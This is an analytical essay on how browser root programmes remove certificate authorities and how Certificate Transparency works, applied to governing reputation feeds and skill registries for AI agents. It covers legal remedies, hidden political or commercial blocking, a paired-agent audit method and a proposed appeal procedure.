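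On 30 May 2025 Google gave two months' notice to Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites a "loss of integrity" but doesn't describe the incidents, so an outsider has to reconstruct the case from the public reports. Both companies had to keep following the rules until their root certificates were removed, and Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) warned that breaking the rules could bring the date forward.

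Some of the removals in 2026 were unrelated to misconduct. Google now wants every root in Chrome to be used only for websites, not also for email or software signing. DigiCert told customers in *Google Chrome Root Removal* (2026) that three of its roots would be removed from Chrome on 1 July under this rule. Wilson's *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes* lists further removals scheduled by Mozilla.

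The same rule ended Chrome's trust in a root belonging to Firmaprofesional, a Spanish authority. In its incident report, *Firmaprofesional* (clopez, 2026), the company admits that it ignored Google's requests for comments on drafts of the rules, yet twice confirmed that it meant to comply. Google notified the company on 10 July that six of its intermediate certificates broke the rule. Firmaprofesional checked the rest, reported a seventh, and corrected Google's description of two others. Google accepted the corrections. Firmaprofesional then moved its website certificates to DigiCert. The open procedure let the company correct Google's account, although this did not change the outcome.

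The case of eMudhra, an Indian authority, moved much faster. On 17 October 2026 a researcher called Wayne sent the root programmes a message signed with the private keys of eight of eMudhra's intermediate authorities. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) explains that eMudhra had generated the keys incorrectly, so since April 2025 anyone could have worked them out from the certificates. Chrome and Firefox blocked the eight authorities on 17 October, Apple on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th.

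On 22 October eMudhra (2026) announced that it would "voluntarily withdraw" from the global SSL/TLS certificate business, which brought in about 1% of its revenue according to IANS's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* (2026). By 10 November Mozilla had also removed one of eMudhra's roots. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026) links the case to reports that two Indian government sites would not load, including the one where small businesses register.

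| Authority | Main reason | Notice | Cut-off | Certificates already in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | Attackers issued certificates, and it stayed silent | August 2011 | Within days | Stopped working |
| Symantec | Unreliable checks | March 2017 | In stages to October 2018 | Stopped working by the end |
| Entrust | Six years of failures | 27 June 2024 | 11 November 2024 | Worked until expiry |
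| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | Repeated failures | 30 May 2025 | 31 July 2025 | Worked until expiry |
| Firmaprofesional | A root with several purposes | 10 July 2026 | 30 September 2026 | Worked until expiry |
| eMudhra | Anyone could recover eight keys | 17 October 2026 | The same day | None under the eight keys, according to eMudhra |

The dates for Entrust, Chunghwa, Netlock and Firmaprofesional are Chrome's.

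### From incident report to removal

When no emergency forces a faster response, a removal for poor conduct usually goes like this:

1. Someone finds a fault, and the authority files a report in Mozilla's public bug tracker. The report gives a timeline, the cause, the affected certificates and a list of repairs with due dates.
2. Competitors, researchers and root programme staff question the authority there, and anyone can read its answers.
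3. If the failures continue, a root programme announces a cut-off date some months ahead.
4. After that date, browsers reject the authority's new certificates but accept the old ones until they expire.
5. The root programme deletes the root once no valid certificate depends on it.

Few reports get past the second step. Unmitigated Risk's *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory* describes a dashboard of 1,690 incidents from 2014 to 2025. At one removal every 1.23 years, there would have been about ten removals in that time, or one for every 170 incidents. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* argues that an authority loses its place much more because of a shallow explanation, a repeated mistake or a broken promise than because of a single error.

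Unmitigated Risk also reports that outsiders (researchers, root programme staff and community tools) catch most of the significant failures, which the authorities' own monitoring misses. Outsiders can only do this if they can find out how an authority operates. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) introduced rules, in force since 1 July, intended to make authorities' operations easier to understand and audit. A reputation service that kept its methods and mistakes private would lose most of this free supervision.

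The fourth step depends on knowing when an authority really issued a certificate. WoSign had put false dates on certificates, so Chrome relies on a timestamp from an independent public log.

### How Certificate Transparency works

Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency after the DigiNotar attack to make secret certificates useless. Chrome has required it for all new certificates since 2018, and Firefox on desktop computers since version 135, according to a thread on *dev-security-policy*, Mozilla's public forum. The process has these steps:

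1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a near-final version to several logs.
2. Each log replies with a signed certificate timestamp. This is a promise to add the entry within a set time, typically 24 hours.
3. The authority includes the timestamps in the finished certificate.
4. The browser checks the logs' signatures and rejects a certificate that lacks enough timestamps.
5. Each log adds the entry to a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that reveals any later change.
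6. Monitors read the new entries and alert domain owners to certificates they may not have requested.

Suppose a log holds eight certificates. It hashes each one to get H1 to H8. It then hashes neighbouring values together in pairs until a single value remains, and signs this top hash along with the number of certificates in the log.

```
                  Top hash
               /            \
          H1234              H5678
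         /     \            /     \
      H12       H34      H56       H78
     /   \     /   \    /   \     /   \
    H1   H2   H3   H4  H5   H6   H7   H8
```

An auditor who wants to confirm that the log contains certificate 3 doesn't need the other seven certificates. The log supplies three hashes, H4, H12 and H5678, which make up the inclusion proof:

1. The auditor computes H3 from the certificate itself.
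2. Hashing H3 with H4 gives H34.
3. Hashing H12 with H34 gives H1234.
4. Hashing H1234 with H5678 gives the top hash, which must match the one the log signed.

Three hashes are enough because each one doubles the number of certificates the calculation covers, from one to two, four and then eight. A proof for a log of about a billion certificates needs only 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. To fake the proof, the log's operator would have to find different inputs that produced the signed top hash, which the hash function is designed to make infeasible.

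The same structure lets the auditor check whether earlier entries in a log have been altered. Suppose the auditor saved the top hash, H1234, when the log held only the first four certificates. The auditor now gets H5678 from the log and hashes the two together. If the result matches the new top hash, the first four certificates are still there, unchanged and in the same order.

A dishonest log operator could keep two trees and show one to browsers and the other to monitors. Auditors in different places can catch this by comparing the top hashes they received. Chrome also requires timestamps from at least two logs, so a certificate can't be hidden through one log alone. Browsers don't usually request an inclusion proof while loading a page, because the request would reveal to the log operator which site the user was visiting. They accept the signed promise to include the certificate, and auditors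 check afterwards that it was included.

*Web PKI Reimagined with Merkle Tree Certificates* (Ristić, 2026) describes a redesign proposed by Google and others that would make the Merkle tree part of the certificate. The browser would then receive proof that the certificate is included in the tree, instead of a promise that it will be.

### What logging misses

A log records a wrongly issued certificate but doesn't stop anyone from using it. An attacker may have up to a day before the entry appears, and longer if nobody is checking the log. Fina, a small Croatian authority, issued certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service, without Cloudflare's permission. They were in the public logs for months before Cloudflare noticed in September 2025. Microsoft trusted Fina at the time but Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not, as Unmitigated Risk pointed out, so Windows and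 Edge users were the main people at risk.

The logs were more useful in the eMudhra case. They contained no certificates from the eight weak intermediates, so nobody could have used the keys to deceive a browser that requires timestamps. The logs can't rule out such deception for software that doesn't require them, which includes much of the software that agents run on. Agents that drive Chrome had the fix on the first day, but those that fetch pages with a Python or Node.js library stayed exposed until their operators installed an update.

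Gradual removals can also go wrong outside browsers. In April 2025 a participant in a Mozilla forum discussion warned that command-line tools such as curl mishandled cut-off dates. Another participant replied that curl, Go and a widely used Python package had fixed the problem. The operator of a self-hosted agent should find out which root store its software uses and who updates it.

### Revocation and shorter lifetimes

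An authority can revoke a certificate before it expires, for instance because someone has stolen its private key. Informing browsers of revocations has proved difficult. According to Google, both traditional methods have faults. Downloading an authority's whole list of revoked certificates can mean fetching a file of nearly 100 MB. Asking the authority's server about one certificate reveals which site the user is visiting, and the server may be too slow to answer.

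Browsers generally accepted a certificate when the revocation check got no answer, because otherwise one authority's broken server would have taken all its customers' sites offline. But an attacker who can intercept a connection can usually block the check as well, so it tended to fail when users most needed it.

Chrome and Firefox now download condensed lists of revoked certificates in advance. Chrome's list covers revoked authorities and any site certificate that its issuer revoked because of a stolen key or withdrawn privileges. Most revocations have routine causes, such as a company changing its name. Mozilla (2026) has proposed separating these from security revocations so that browsers can enforce the urgent ones more reliably. Reputation feeds could likewise separate "dangerous" entries from "out of date" ones.

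Browser makers and authorities have also agreed to shorten the maximum lifetime of certificates, which fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Let's Encrypt made six-day certificates generally available in January, as Ristić reported in *Cryptography & Security Newsletter*. If a thief steals a key at a random point in a certificate's life, the certificate has on average half its life left. That is 199 days under the 398-day limit, about 24 days under the 2029 limit and 3 days for a six-day certificate.

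However, short-lived certificates make sites depend more continuously on their authority. An authority that refuses to renew a six-day certificate can take a site offline within a week, and a long outage at the authority could do the same to all its customers. Sites can tolerate this because renewal is automatic and another authority can issue an equivalent certificate in minutes. An agent would be much more vulnerable if it needed a new "trusted" rating every six days from the only service that shops consult.

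### Governments and the root programmes

In March 2025 Taiwan's digital ministry asked the American browser maker Mozilla to postpone removing a Chunghwa Telecom root, which Mozilla had scheduled for removal because of its age. The ministry needed the delay to keep government websites working while it replaced about 12,000 of their certificates. Wilson (2025) published the request in *Postponement of Removal of Websites Trust Bit for ePKI Root CA* and asked for comments, and Mozilla settled on a delay of two or three months.

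The European Union chose to legislate through its revised eIDAS regulation on electronic identity, in force since May 2024. The regulation covers "qualified" website certificates, which name the organisation behind a site, and national regulators supervise the companies that issue them. Article 45 obliges browser makers to recognise these certificates and display the organisation's name, and it forbids mandatory requirements beyond those in the regulation. A browser maker may act against a certificate on substantiated security concerns, but it must notify the authorities. If the national regulator investigates and lets the issuer keep its status, it asks the browser maker to end the measure.

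Supporters argued that elected lawmakers, rather than a handful of American companies, should decide which European authorities count. They also wanted website visitors to know which legal entity they were dealing with. People might not benefit from this, since Google moved a similar company label out of Chrome's address bar in 2019 after research found that users didn't notice it. An AI agent, however, could compare the company named in a certificate with the one on the invoice.

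Opponents included Mozilla and more than 500 scientists and researchers who signed an open letter in November 2023. They feared that any member state could approve an authority that every browser had to accept, then use it to intercept traffic. They also feared that browsers would no longer be able to require safeguards such as transparency logs. DigiNotar was an awkward precedent for the law's supporters, because Dutch regulators had supervised it and the Dutch government used its certificates.

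Lawmakers added a recital saying that recognition does not affect browsers' freedom to secure connections as they think best. This suggests a workable division in which browsers choose whom to trust for encryption and use the qualified certificate only to display a name. The conflict would return if a government insisted that its approved certificates also secure the connection.

Kazakhstan shows why browser makers' freedom to refuse a certificate matters. In July 2019 its government had internet providers tell customers to install a state root certificate. On devices that had it, the state could read and alter encrypted traffic, and researchers found it intercepting connections to Google and Facebook. No root programme had accepted the certificate, so it worked only where people installed it by hand. In August Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked even those copies, and they did so again when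 the government tried again in December 2020. The case is weak evidence of what a European government would do, because an EU authority would face audits and courts that Kazakhstan's did not, but it is better evidence of what browser makers can prevent when no law restricts them.

### Where the comparison with reputation services fails

A certificate records a fact that somebody can check. If the pump dealer finds an unfamiliar certificate for its domain in a log, it knows whether it asked for one. A verdict of "probable fraud", however, is a judgement. A log could prove that a service issued the verdict at 14:10 on 3 November and withdrew it nine days later, but it couldn't prove whether the dealer was a fraud.

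Such a log would still help. The dealer could discover a verdict that nobody had told it about. The service couldn't quietly delete its mistakes, so researchers could sample old verdicts and estimate its error rate.

Publishing verdicts can cause harm that publishing certificates doesn't. An open list of suspected frauds could ruin an honest shop before anyone had reviewed the case, and criminals would learn from it when to change domains. A service could reduce both problems by logging only a hash computed from the domain, the verdict and a long random number, then giving the number to the domain's verified owner. The owner could confirm that the entry was in the log, but anyone without the number couldn't guess which domain it concerned. Researchers would need separate access to the full records.

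Certificate authorities also differ in that a site chooses its own and can go to another if the first refuses. The dealer doesn't choose the services that rate it, and a good rating from one doesn't cancel a bad rating from another. Competition among reputation services therefore protects those being judged much less than competition among certificate authorities does.

The companies that make agent runtimes are the closest equivalent to root programmes, because they choose whose verdicts their software acts on. They could require published criteria, regular accuracy tests and public incident reports, and drop a service that kept breaking its promises. But they couldn't copy the gradual removal. Browsers can honour a careless authority's old certificates until they expire because most of them are sound, whereas keeping a careless reputation service's old verdicts would prolong the harm done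 by its false positives. A runtime maker would therefore need a tested replacement ready before the cut-off date.

Some proposals for agents already use tamper-evident records. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes MolTrust, which Kroehl's company has run since March 2026. After two agents interact, both sign a record of the interaction. MolTrust combines these records in a Merkle tree, anchors the tree on a blockchain, and computes a trust score for each agent from its history. The signatures show that both agents acknowledged the interaction, which open registries such as ERC-8004 rarely establish. However, two colluding agents could sign records of sales that never happened.

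MolTrust also issues signed verdicts that anyone can recompute from published rules. A rule might require a counterparty to score at least 60 or a payment to stay under a limit. Recomputing works well for rules like these, but it would work badly for skill scanners based on language models, because their verdicts often change between runs.

Kroehl concedes that one organisation runs the registry. His remedy, the Combined Evidence Protocol, would let outsiders check whether the party controlling admission to a marketplace had followed its own rules. The check counts only if enough independent participants have adopted the rules, no participant or cluster holds too large a share, and a waiting period has passed. MolTrust has published this part only as a roadmap. Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, says the Agent Name Service lets a business check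 whether an agent's owner or software has changed, and facts of this kind suit a log better.

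## Preventing blocking for political or commercial reasons, and giving the blocked a remedy

A log of verdicts would show when a service blocked the pump dealer, but not who wanted the dealer blocked. Software that enforces a feed applies its entries the same way, whether they stop fraud or were requested by a government or a competitor. People are also less likely to question an entry if the feed has a good record against real threats.

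### How a safety list comes to serve other purposes

Governments that want to suppress something online often can't reach the people who publish or read it. *Censorship by Proxy* (Kreimer, 2006) describes how governments instead enlist the companies in between, which carry traffic, provide services such as payments, or direct people's attention, as search engines do. Kreimer points out that a speaker whom search engines ignore is no more able to reach a mass audience than one who stays silent. A reputation feed that AI agents consult could likewise keep a shop from reaching customers.

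An intermediary such as a feed operator has little reason to resist a government's blocking request, since refusing may bring a fine and delisting one parts dealer costs it almost nothing. If it does refuse, the would-be censor can try another company in the chain, as EFF's *Upstream Providers* observes.

Some scholars welcome control through intermediaries. Kreimer cites Joel Reidenberg, who saw it as a way for states to enforce democratically chosen law. This argument is strong when a court has publicly ruled against a site, but much weaker for informal pressure, which leaves a shop with no order to challenge. In *Orwell's Armchair*, Bambauer (2012) considers even open censorship laws, such as the proposed Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), preferable to indirect methods.

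SOPA failed in the US Congress in 2012 after mass protests. According to the publisher's summary of Tusikov's book *Chokepoints*, a small group of corporations with tacit government backing then carried out many of the bill's measures through secret agreements. Her dissertation, also called *Chokepoints*, examines eight agreements from 2010 to 2013, under which firms such as Google and PayPal acted against websites selling counterfeit goods. The agreements were officially voluntary, but Tusikov found that governments had coerced the firms to varying degrees. The firms also had financial and reputational reasons to cooperate. Bridy (2018) argues that anti-piracy deals of this kind made it seem normal for companies to regulate speech under state pressure, which could undermine constitutional limits on official censorship.

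Some states have far more of this power than others. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut off an adversary (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 to comply with EU sanctions. A state could use a reputation service in both ways, because each lookup reveals what an agent is about to open and the service's verdict can stop the agent from opening it. Google and Cloudflare are American companies, so the US government is probably in the best position to do this.

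### Documented cases and feared ones

| Source of pressure | Documented elsewhere | Known for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | In 2019 GitHub, a platform for sharing code, restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with US sanctions | None confirmed |
| Officials acting without a court order | Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks in December 2010, after US officials condemned it | None |
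| Rights holders | The eight agreements that Tusikov examined | Anthropic's browser extension blocks known sources of pirated content |
| Advertisers and payment companies | In July 2025 the game shop Itch.io hid its adult games from search under pressure from payment companies | On domains new to its service, Cloudflare by default blocks agents from pages with ads |
| Competitors | For years, Tencent's messaging app WeChat blocked links to Taobao, a rival's shopping site, until Chinese regulators intervened in 2021 | None |

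The two agent policies in the last column are public. Nobody seems to have shown that a feed used by agents secretly blocked a site for political or commercial reasons, but few people could notice such blocking, so the lack of evidence is only slightly reassuring.

Some decisions are hard to classify. ClawHub's "malicious" label on the skill that promoted ways around CAPTCHAs protected websites rather than the skill's users. Cloudflare was enforcing site owners' wishes about crawling when it removed Perplexity from its list.

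### Why misuse is harder to see when an agent browses

*Zango Inc v. Kaspersky Lab Inc* (2009) was a case in the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, about security software that blocked an advertising program. In a concurring opinion, Judge Fisher illustrated the basic problem with a hypothetical browser that secretly filtered search results to hide sites that criticised its maker or favoured its competitors. Users who didn't know about the filtering would not switch browsers or complain to the hidden sites. Kaspersky replied that its own software showed a pop-up before it blocked anything, but conceded that its legal protection didn't depend on the pop-up.

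Goldman (2009), in *Anti-Spyware Company Protected by 47 USC 230(c)(2)*, was confident that a biased browser maker would lose its customers if anyone exposed the bias, so the law might not need to intervene. That requires someone to discover the bias. Zango learned from customer complaints that Kaspersky was blocking its program. But when an agent encounters a blocked dealer, it buys the pump from another, so its owner has nothing to complain about.

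Political blocking could be even harder to notice. Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise reactions to a new law, and the feed blocks two opposition newspapers. The agent finds other articles and writes a fluent summary. The reader wouldn't realise that anything was missing unless they knew what those newspapers had published.

### Testing with paired agents

An outside group can look for hidden blocking by running two agents that differ only in whether they use the feed:

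1. Choose a fixed set of sites. Half should be contested sites that somebody powerful might want to hide, such as competitors of the feed's owner or critics of a government. Match each with a control site of similar age, size and country.
2. Give both agents the same model, instructions, software version and network location, but connect only one to the feed. Run them on isolated machines without passwords or payment details, because one of them has no protection.
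3. Every day, have both agents open every site at about the same time. Then give them search tasks whose answers ought to mention some of the sites, since a feed may remove search results as well as block pages.
4. Record the results at the enforcement point and keep the agents' final answers.
5. Run a third agent, also without the feed. Differences between the two agents without the feed show how much the results vary by chance.
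6. Compare the logs each day, retry every site where they differ, and note when each block begins and ends.
7. Have reviewers examine the blocked sites for real threats without knowing which group each site belongs to. Ask the service to explain the blocks that remain.

Suppose the test covers 200 contested sites and 200 controls, and one day's logs show the following invented results.

| Group | Opened only by the agent without the feed | Opened only by the agent with the feed |
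|---|---|---|
| 200 contested sites | 20 | 2 |
| 200 controls | 5 | 3 |

A feed can't help an agent open a page, so the last column shows ordinary failures, such as timeouts. Subtracting these failures suggests that the feed blocked about 18 contested sites (9%) and 2 controls (1%).

If the feed had no effect, each of the 22 differences among the contested sites would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of at least 20 going against the agent with the feed would be about 1 in 16,500. For the controls, a split of 5 to 3 or worse would happen 36% of the time, so it is not evidence of blocking. The contested sites also differ from the controls. Of the 25 sites that only the agent without the feed could open, 20 were contested, and a share that high would occur in about 1 in 650 tests if group made no difference.

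These results would show that the feed affects contested sites more, but not why. Suppose reviewers find real security problems on 6 of the 20 contested sites and 3 of the 5 controls. That leaves 14 contested sites and 2 controls unexplained. If 11 of the 14 share a hosting company, the service may have a crude rule against that company. If the 14 have little in common except that they compete with the feed's owner, there is more reason to suspect that the service is blocking them for commercial reasons.

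The timing of a block can also suggest its motive. Enigma, a security software company, sued its competitor Malwarebytes over blocking. *Enigma Software Group USA LLC v. Malwarebytes Inc*, a June 2024 order from the Northern District of California, describes Enigma's allegation that Malwarebytes began blocking all of Enigma's web domains immediately after a December 2016 press release. That looks like retaliation, but the press release announced an installer that disabled Malwarebytes' software, which a security company might reasonably treat as a threat.

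A site that stays blocked all month is still one blocked site, so repeating the test for 30 days doesn't produce 12,000 independent results. The choice of sites matters more than the number of days. If a feed wrongly blocks 10 of 100,000 shops, a random sample of 200 has about a 2% chance of including any of them, so testers should invite businesses and publishers to nominate sites. They should also use ordinary customer accounts, in case the service treats known testers differently.

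### Rules that make misuse harder

A service can require its staff to record who asked for each entry and whether the reason is a security threat, a legal order or a business policy. The feed should also include the reason. Web servers already use status code 451 for pages withheld for legal reasons. With a similar code in the feed, an agent could tell its user that a French court had ordered a block, and its operator could limit the block to France.

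When an entry concerns a competitor, a critic or a customer's rival, someone outside the company should approve it. The service should also publish how many government requests it receives and how many it refuses, as far as the law allows.

Kroehl proposes an outside check of admission rules, but the check wouldn't show whether the rules were fair. A marketplace that openly excluded its owner's rivals could pass it.

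### What US courts have decided

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects companies that give people the technical means to block material that the company or the user considers "otherwise objectionable". The Ninth Circuit held in the Zango case that this protected Kaspersky. When Zango complained that users couldn't effectively override the block, the court answered that unhappy users could uninstall Kaspersky's software and buy something less restrictive. The court didn't decide whether the law limits what a company may call objectionable or requires it to act in good faith, because Zango had raised those arguments too late.

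In *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 doesn't protect blocking driven by anticompetitive motives. For eight years neither company had flagged the other's products. Then, in October 2016, Malwarebytes expanded its criteria for "potentially unwanted programs" to include programs that users did not seem to like, and began quarantining Enigma's two most popular products. A dissenting judge thought the law was too broadly worded to support the majority's exception.

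Malwarebytes then argued that its labels were only opinions. The Ninth Circuit held in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2023) that a security company makes a factual claim that a court can test when it calls a competitor's software "malicious" or a "threat". The court found "potentially unwanted program" too vague to test. This gives services an incentive to use vague labels, which are legally safer but give the blocked company less information about what to fix.

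In June 2024 the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the remaining claims. False advertising law covers only commercial promotion, and Enigma alleged that the labels appeared in a free trial beside an "Upgrade Now" button. Malwarebytes argued that reasonable customers would not take the labels to mean malware, because it had published its definitions of "threat" and "malicious". The court disagreed because Enigma said it had received hundreds of complaints from users who had seen the labels (Tushnet, *Is a free trial version "commercial speech"?*, 2024). Publishing criteria is therefore not a complete defence if the label misleads people.

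In these rulings, the courts decided only that Enigma's allegations, if true, were enough for the case to continue. No court has found that Malwarebytes acted from anticompetitive motives, and the June 2024 order seems to be the latest published ruling on the claims.

The dissenting judge in 2023 warned that security companies might face liability whenever a court disagreed with their classifications. Goldman, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Malwarebytes, argues in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law* that vendors will stop flagging rival security products even when the products deserve it. The risk is real, since fake security software is a common form of fraud. Having an outside party approve verdicts on competitors would reduce this risk, because a vendor could show that someone with no stake in the sale had reached the same conclusion.

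Defending such a case has also become more expensive. EFF reported in August 2026 that in *California v. Meta* the Ninth Circuit had ruled that a company can't immediately appeal when a court denies it Section 230 protection. A feed operator denied that protection might have to go through a full trial before appealing, though the case wasn't about filters.

If officials pressed a reputation service to block the shop, the shop may have a claim against them. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. But the shop would have to learn about the pressure and show that it went beyond persuasion.

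A blocked party that wins in court may also get little money. Spamhaus, a British non-profit, lists the network addresses of spammers, and internet providers use the list to block mail. After Spamhaus listed e360, an American marketing company, e360 sued and won by default when Spamhaus stopped defending the case. The court awarded e360 $11,715,000 and ordered Spamhaus to stop causing e360's mail to be blocked and to publish an apology, according to Broache (2007), in *Court tosses $11 million judgment against Spamhaus*. An appeals court threw out both the award and the order.

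After a trial on damages, the award fell to $27,002. In *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project* (2011), the Seventh Circuit cut it to $3 because e360 had calculated lost revenue instead of lost profit. The company had also ignored deadlines and belatedly raised its loss estimate from $11.7 million to $135 million, so a better-prepared business might have recovered more. Because Spamhaus lost by default, the courts never decided whether the listing was justified.

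### What remains untested for agents

No court seems to have applied these rulings to a reputation service for agents. A feed that filters links for agents probably qualifies for Section 230 protection, since Kaspersky qualified by offering filtering software that fetched updates from a shared server. But the law protects tools that restrict access to "material", and an agent visiting a shop is not obviously material, so it is unclear whether the law covers a service that helps the shop turn the agent away.

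The court in Zango also relied on users' freedom to change software, noting that they had chosen to buy and install Kaspersky's product. An agent's user may never have heard of the feed. A court could decide that this weakens the case for immunity, or that the relevant choice is the developer's decision to connect the feed.

The Enigma rulings may not help the pump dealer, because the dealer doesn't compete with the company that rates it. False advertising law also requires a statement that deceives its audience, and it isn't settled whether a verdict read only by software can deceive anyone. The dealer would also struggle to prove a loss, because it would have to estimate the profit on orders that agents never placed.

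### European rules that might apply

The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give users reasons for removing or restricting their posts. Online platforms above a certain size must also offer a free complaints process, and users can take disputes to certified outside bodies. A skill registry with European publishers is probably a hosting service, so a publisher whose skill it removed would have some of these rights. These rules probably don't cover a feed that blocks an independent shop, because the shop hasn't posted anything on the feed.

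A 2019 EU regulation on fairness for businesses that use platforms requires marketplaces to explain suspensions and search engines to disclose their main ranking factors. The European Commission proposed repealing it in November 2025, so its status may have changed.

Competition law could apply to a feed that harms its owner's rivals. The Digital Markets Act bars Google from favouring its own services in search rankings, and general EU competition law forbids any dominant company to abuse its position. In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a €2.42 billion fine on Google for promoting its own shopping comparison service and demoting competitors. A shop could argue that a feed owner who marks rivals as unsafe is doing something similar, but it would have to prove that the owner was dominant, and there are no reliable market-share figures for agent reputation services. The Google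 case took almost 14 years from the opening of the investigation to the final judgment, which is too slow to save a small shop.

### The comparison with credit bureaus

In a 2026 article, theCUBE Research argued that agent registries are becoming credit bureaus without the legal duties. In both cases, a private company keeps a file and calculates a score from observed behaviour, and businesses may turn people away based on a model those people can't see or challenge. According to the article, it took fifty years and several laws to restrain credit bureaus, while the agent industry is rebuilding them in eighteen months. Networks can also check the registry before a request reaches a shop, so the shop may not know that the network turned a customer away.

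The writer, who signs as Amit, promotes Agentcy Labs, which offers to keep the kind of public record of trust decisions that the article recommends, though the comparison can still be sound. The article also proposes that no company should both supply the evidence and issue the verdict, which would rule out most security firms because they collect samples and judge them. Separating the appeal from the original verdict would be easier.

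The US Fair Credit Reporting Act, passed in 1970 and amended several times, shows what the missing duties might look like.

| What the Act gives a consumer | What an equivalent would give the pump dealer |
|---|---|
| A business that refuses someone because of a report must say so and name the bureau | A message that an agent refused the dealer, with the name of the service |
| The person can see the file, free of charge after a refusal | Access to the score and the evidence behind it |
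| The bureau must follow reasonable procedures to make reports as accurate as possible | Regular, published accuracy tests |
| The bureau must investigate disputes free of charge, normally within 30 days, and delete what it can't verify | A deadline, and removal if the evidence doesn't hold up |
| At the person's request, the bureau must tell recent recipients about a deletion | A correction sent to the feed's users |
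| Most negative entries expire after seven years | An expiry date, probably within days or weeks |
| For a wilful violation, a court can award $100 to $1,000 without proof of loss | Some compensation without having to count lost orders |

The last right would have been worth more to a single wronged consumer than e360's judgment. But legal duties don't guarantee accuracy. In a Federal Trade Commission study published in 2013, about 5% of consumers had credit report errors serious enough that the consumers might pay more for a loan.

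The main objection to the comparison is that software and companies don't have the same claim to protection as consumers. The Act protects individuals, who may need a loan for a home and can't stop bureaus from keeping files on them. An agent has no home or private life, and its developer can correct it and register it again. A company can advertise or find another sales channel. Dun & Bradstreet has long sold credit reports on businesses, and the Act mostly doesn't cover those reports. Giving the owner of every listed web address full rights would also help criminals, who could use the disclosed evidence to avoid detection and could swamp the service with disputes.

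This objection holds for the software but is weaker for the people behind it. Experian's registry ties agents to verified consumers, so a bad score could follow a person from shop to shop, and the Act might then apply. The pump dealer may be one person who depends on the shop for a living. Companies that sell business credit reports can also have duties. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission finalised an order that requires Dun & Bradstreet to delete or reinvestigate, at no charge, entries that businesses dispute.

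European law may already go further where a score concerns a person. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision about someone if a lender relies heavily on it. A service might therefore share responsibility when an agent's runtime automatically turns its score into a refusal. The same reasoning suggests that a service should offer more process the more harm its verdict does without anyone reconsidering it. It should offer a real appeal to a shop that every agent refuses, but very little process is needed for a phishing page that exists for ten minutes.

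### A minimum appeal procedure

Any service whose verdicts software enforces automatically should offer at least the following:

1. Notify the owner when the block takes effect, using the contact address on the site or in the registry. The service may delay the notice by up to three days if it would help an attacker, but someone must record why. A public status page covers owners whom the service can't reach.
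2. Give the reason. State the rule, the exact address or file, the time of the verdict and the version of the scanner. Say whether the block rests on a security threat, a legal order or a business policy, and who asked for it.
3. Show the evidence, such as a copy of the page or the offending lines of code. The service can withhold its detection methods and the names of people who reported the site, but the reviewer must see everything.
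4. Answer by a deadline. A person should decide within two working days if the block stops a business from trading, and within ten otherwise. If the service misses the deadline, the block becomes a warning unless a second member of staff confirms continuing harm.
5. Offer an independent review. Somebody who took no part in the original verdict should handle the first appeal, and an outside reviewer should handle the next. Disputes involving a competitor or a government request should go straight to the outside reviewer, whose pay must not depend on the result.
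6. Send the correction to every user of the feed. It should identify the withdrawn entry and give a reason, so that users can delete their copies and tell anyone they passed the verdict to.

The 30 days that the Fair Credit Reporting Act allows for investigating a dispute would be too long for a blocked shop. A shop that earns a profit of 200 euros a day from agents' orders would lose 6,000 euros in 30 days, compared with 400 euros in two. Criminals will appeal too, so a block should normally stay in force during the review. The service can also limit repeated appeals that contain nothing new, much as Google does for Safe Browsing.

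A service has to prepare before it can send out corrections. Spamhaus offered its list free on the internet without recording who used it, so it couldn't have told every user that an entry was wrong. A service can avoid this by registering its users, or by publishing withdrawals in the feed itself and requiring users to apply them promptly as a condition of use. Its regular rollback drills will then show which users keep enforcing withdrawn verdicts, and it can cut them off.

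## Deciding when to use reputation services to restrain harmful agents

A service that always gave notice and waited for a reply before blocking anything would treat honest publishers well, but it would let some attacks run for days. The case for central control depends on the need to stop those attacks quickly.

### What a single update can do

Suppose an attacker takes over the account that publishes the parts-diagram skill and releases a version that copies users' saved passwords to an outside server. A court could hardly act before the passwords were stolen, and a regulator would first have to find out who had installed the skill. The registry can stop new downloads within minutes. If agents' software rechecks installed skills, the same registry entry can also disable every existing copy. A feed can warn all its users to avoid a hacked shop just as quickly, and an identity service can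 withdraw the credential of an agent that has begun to steal. Browser makers can already act this quickly. Chrome and Firefox blocked eMudhra's weak authorities on the day the problem came to light.

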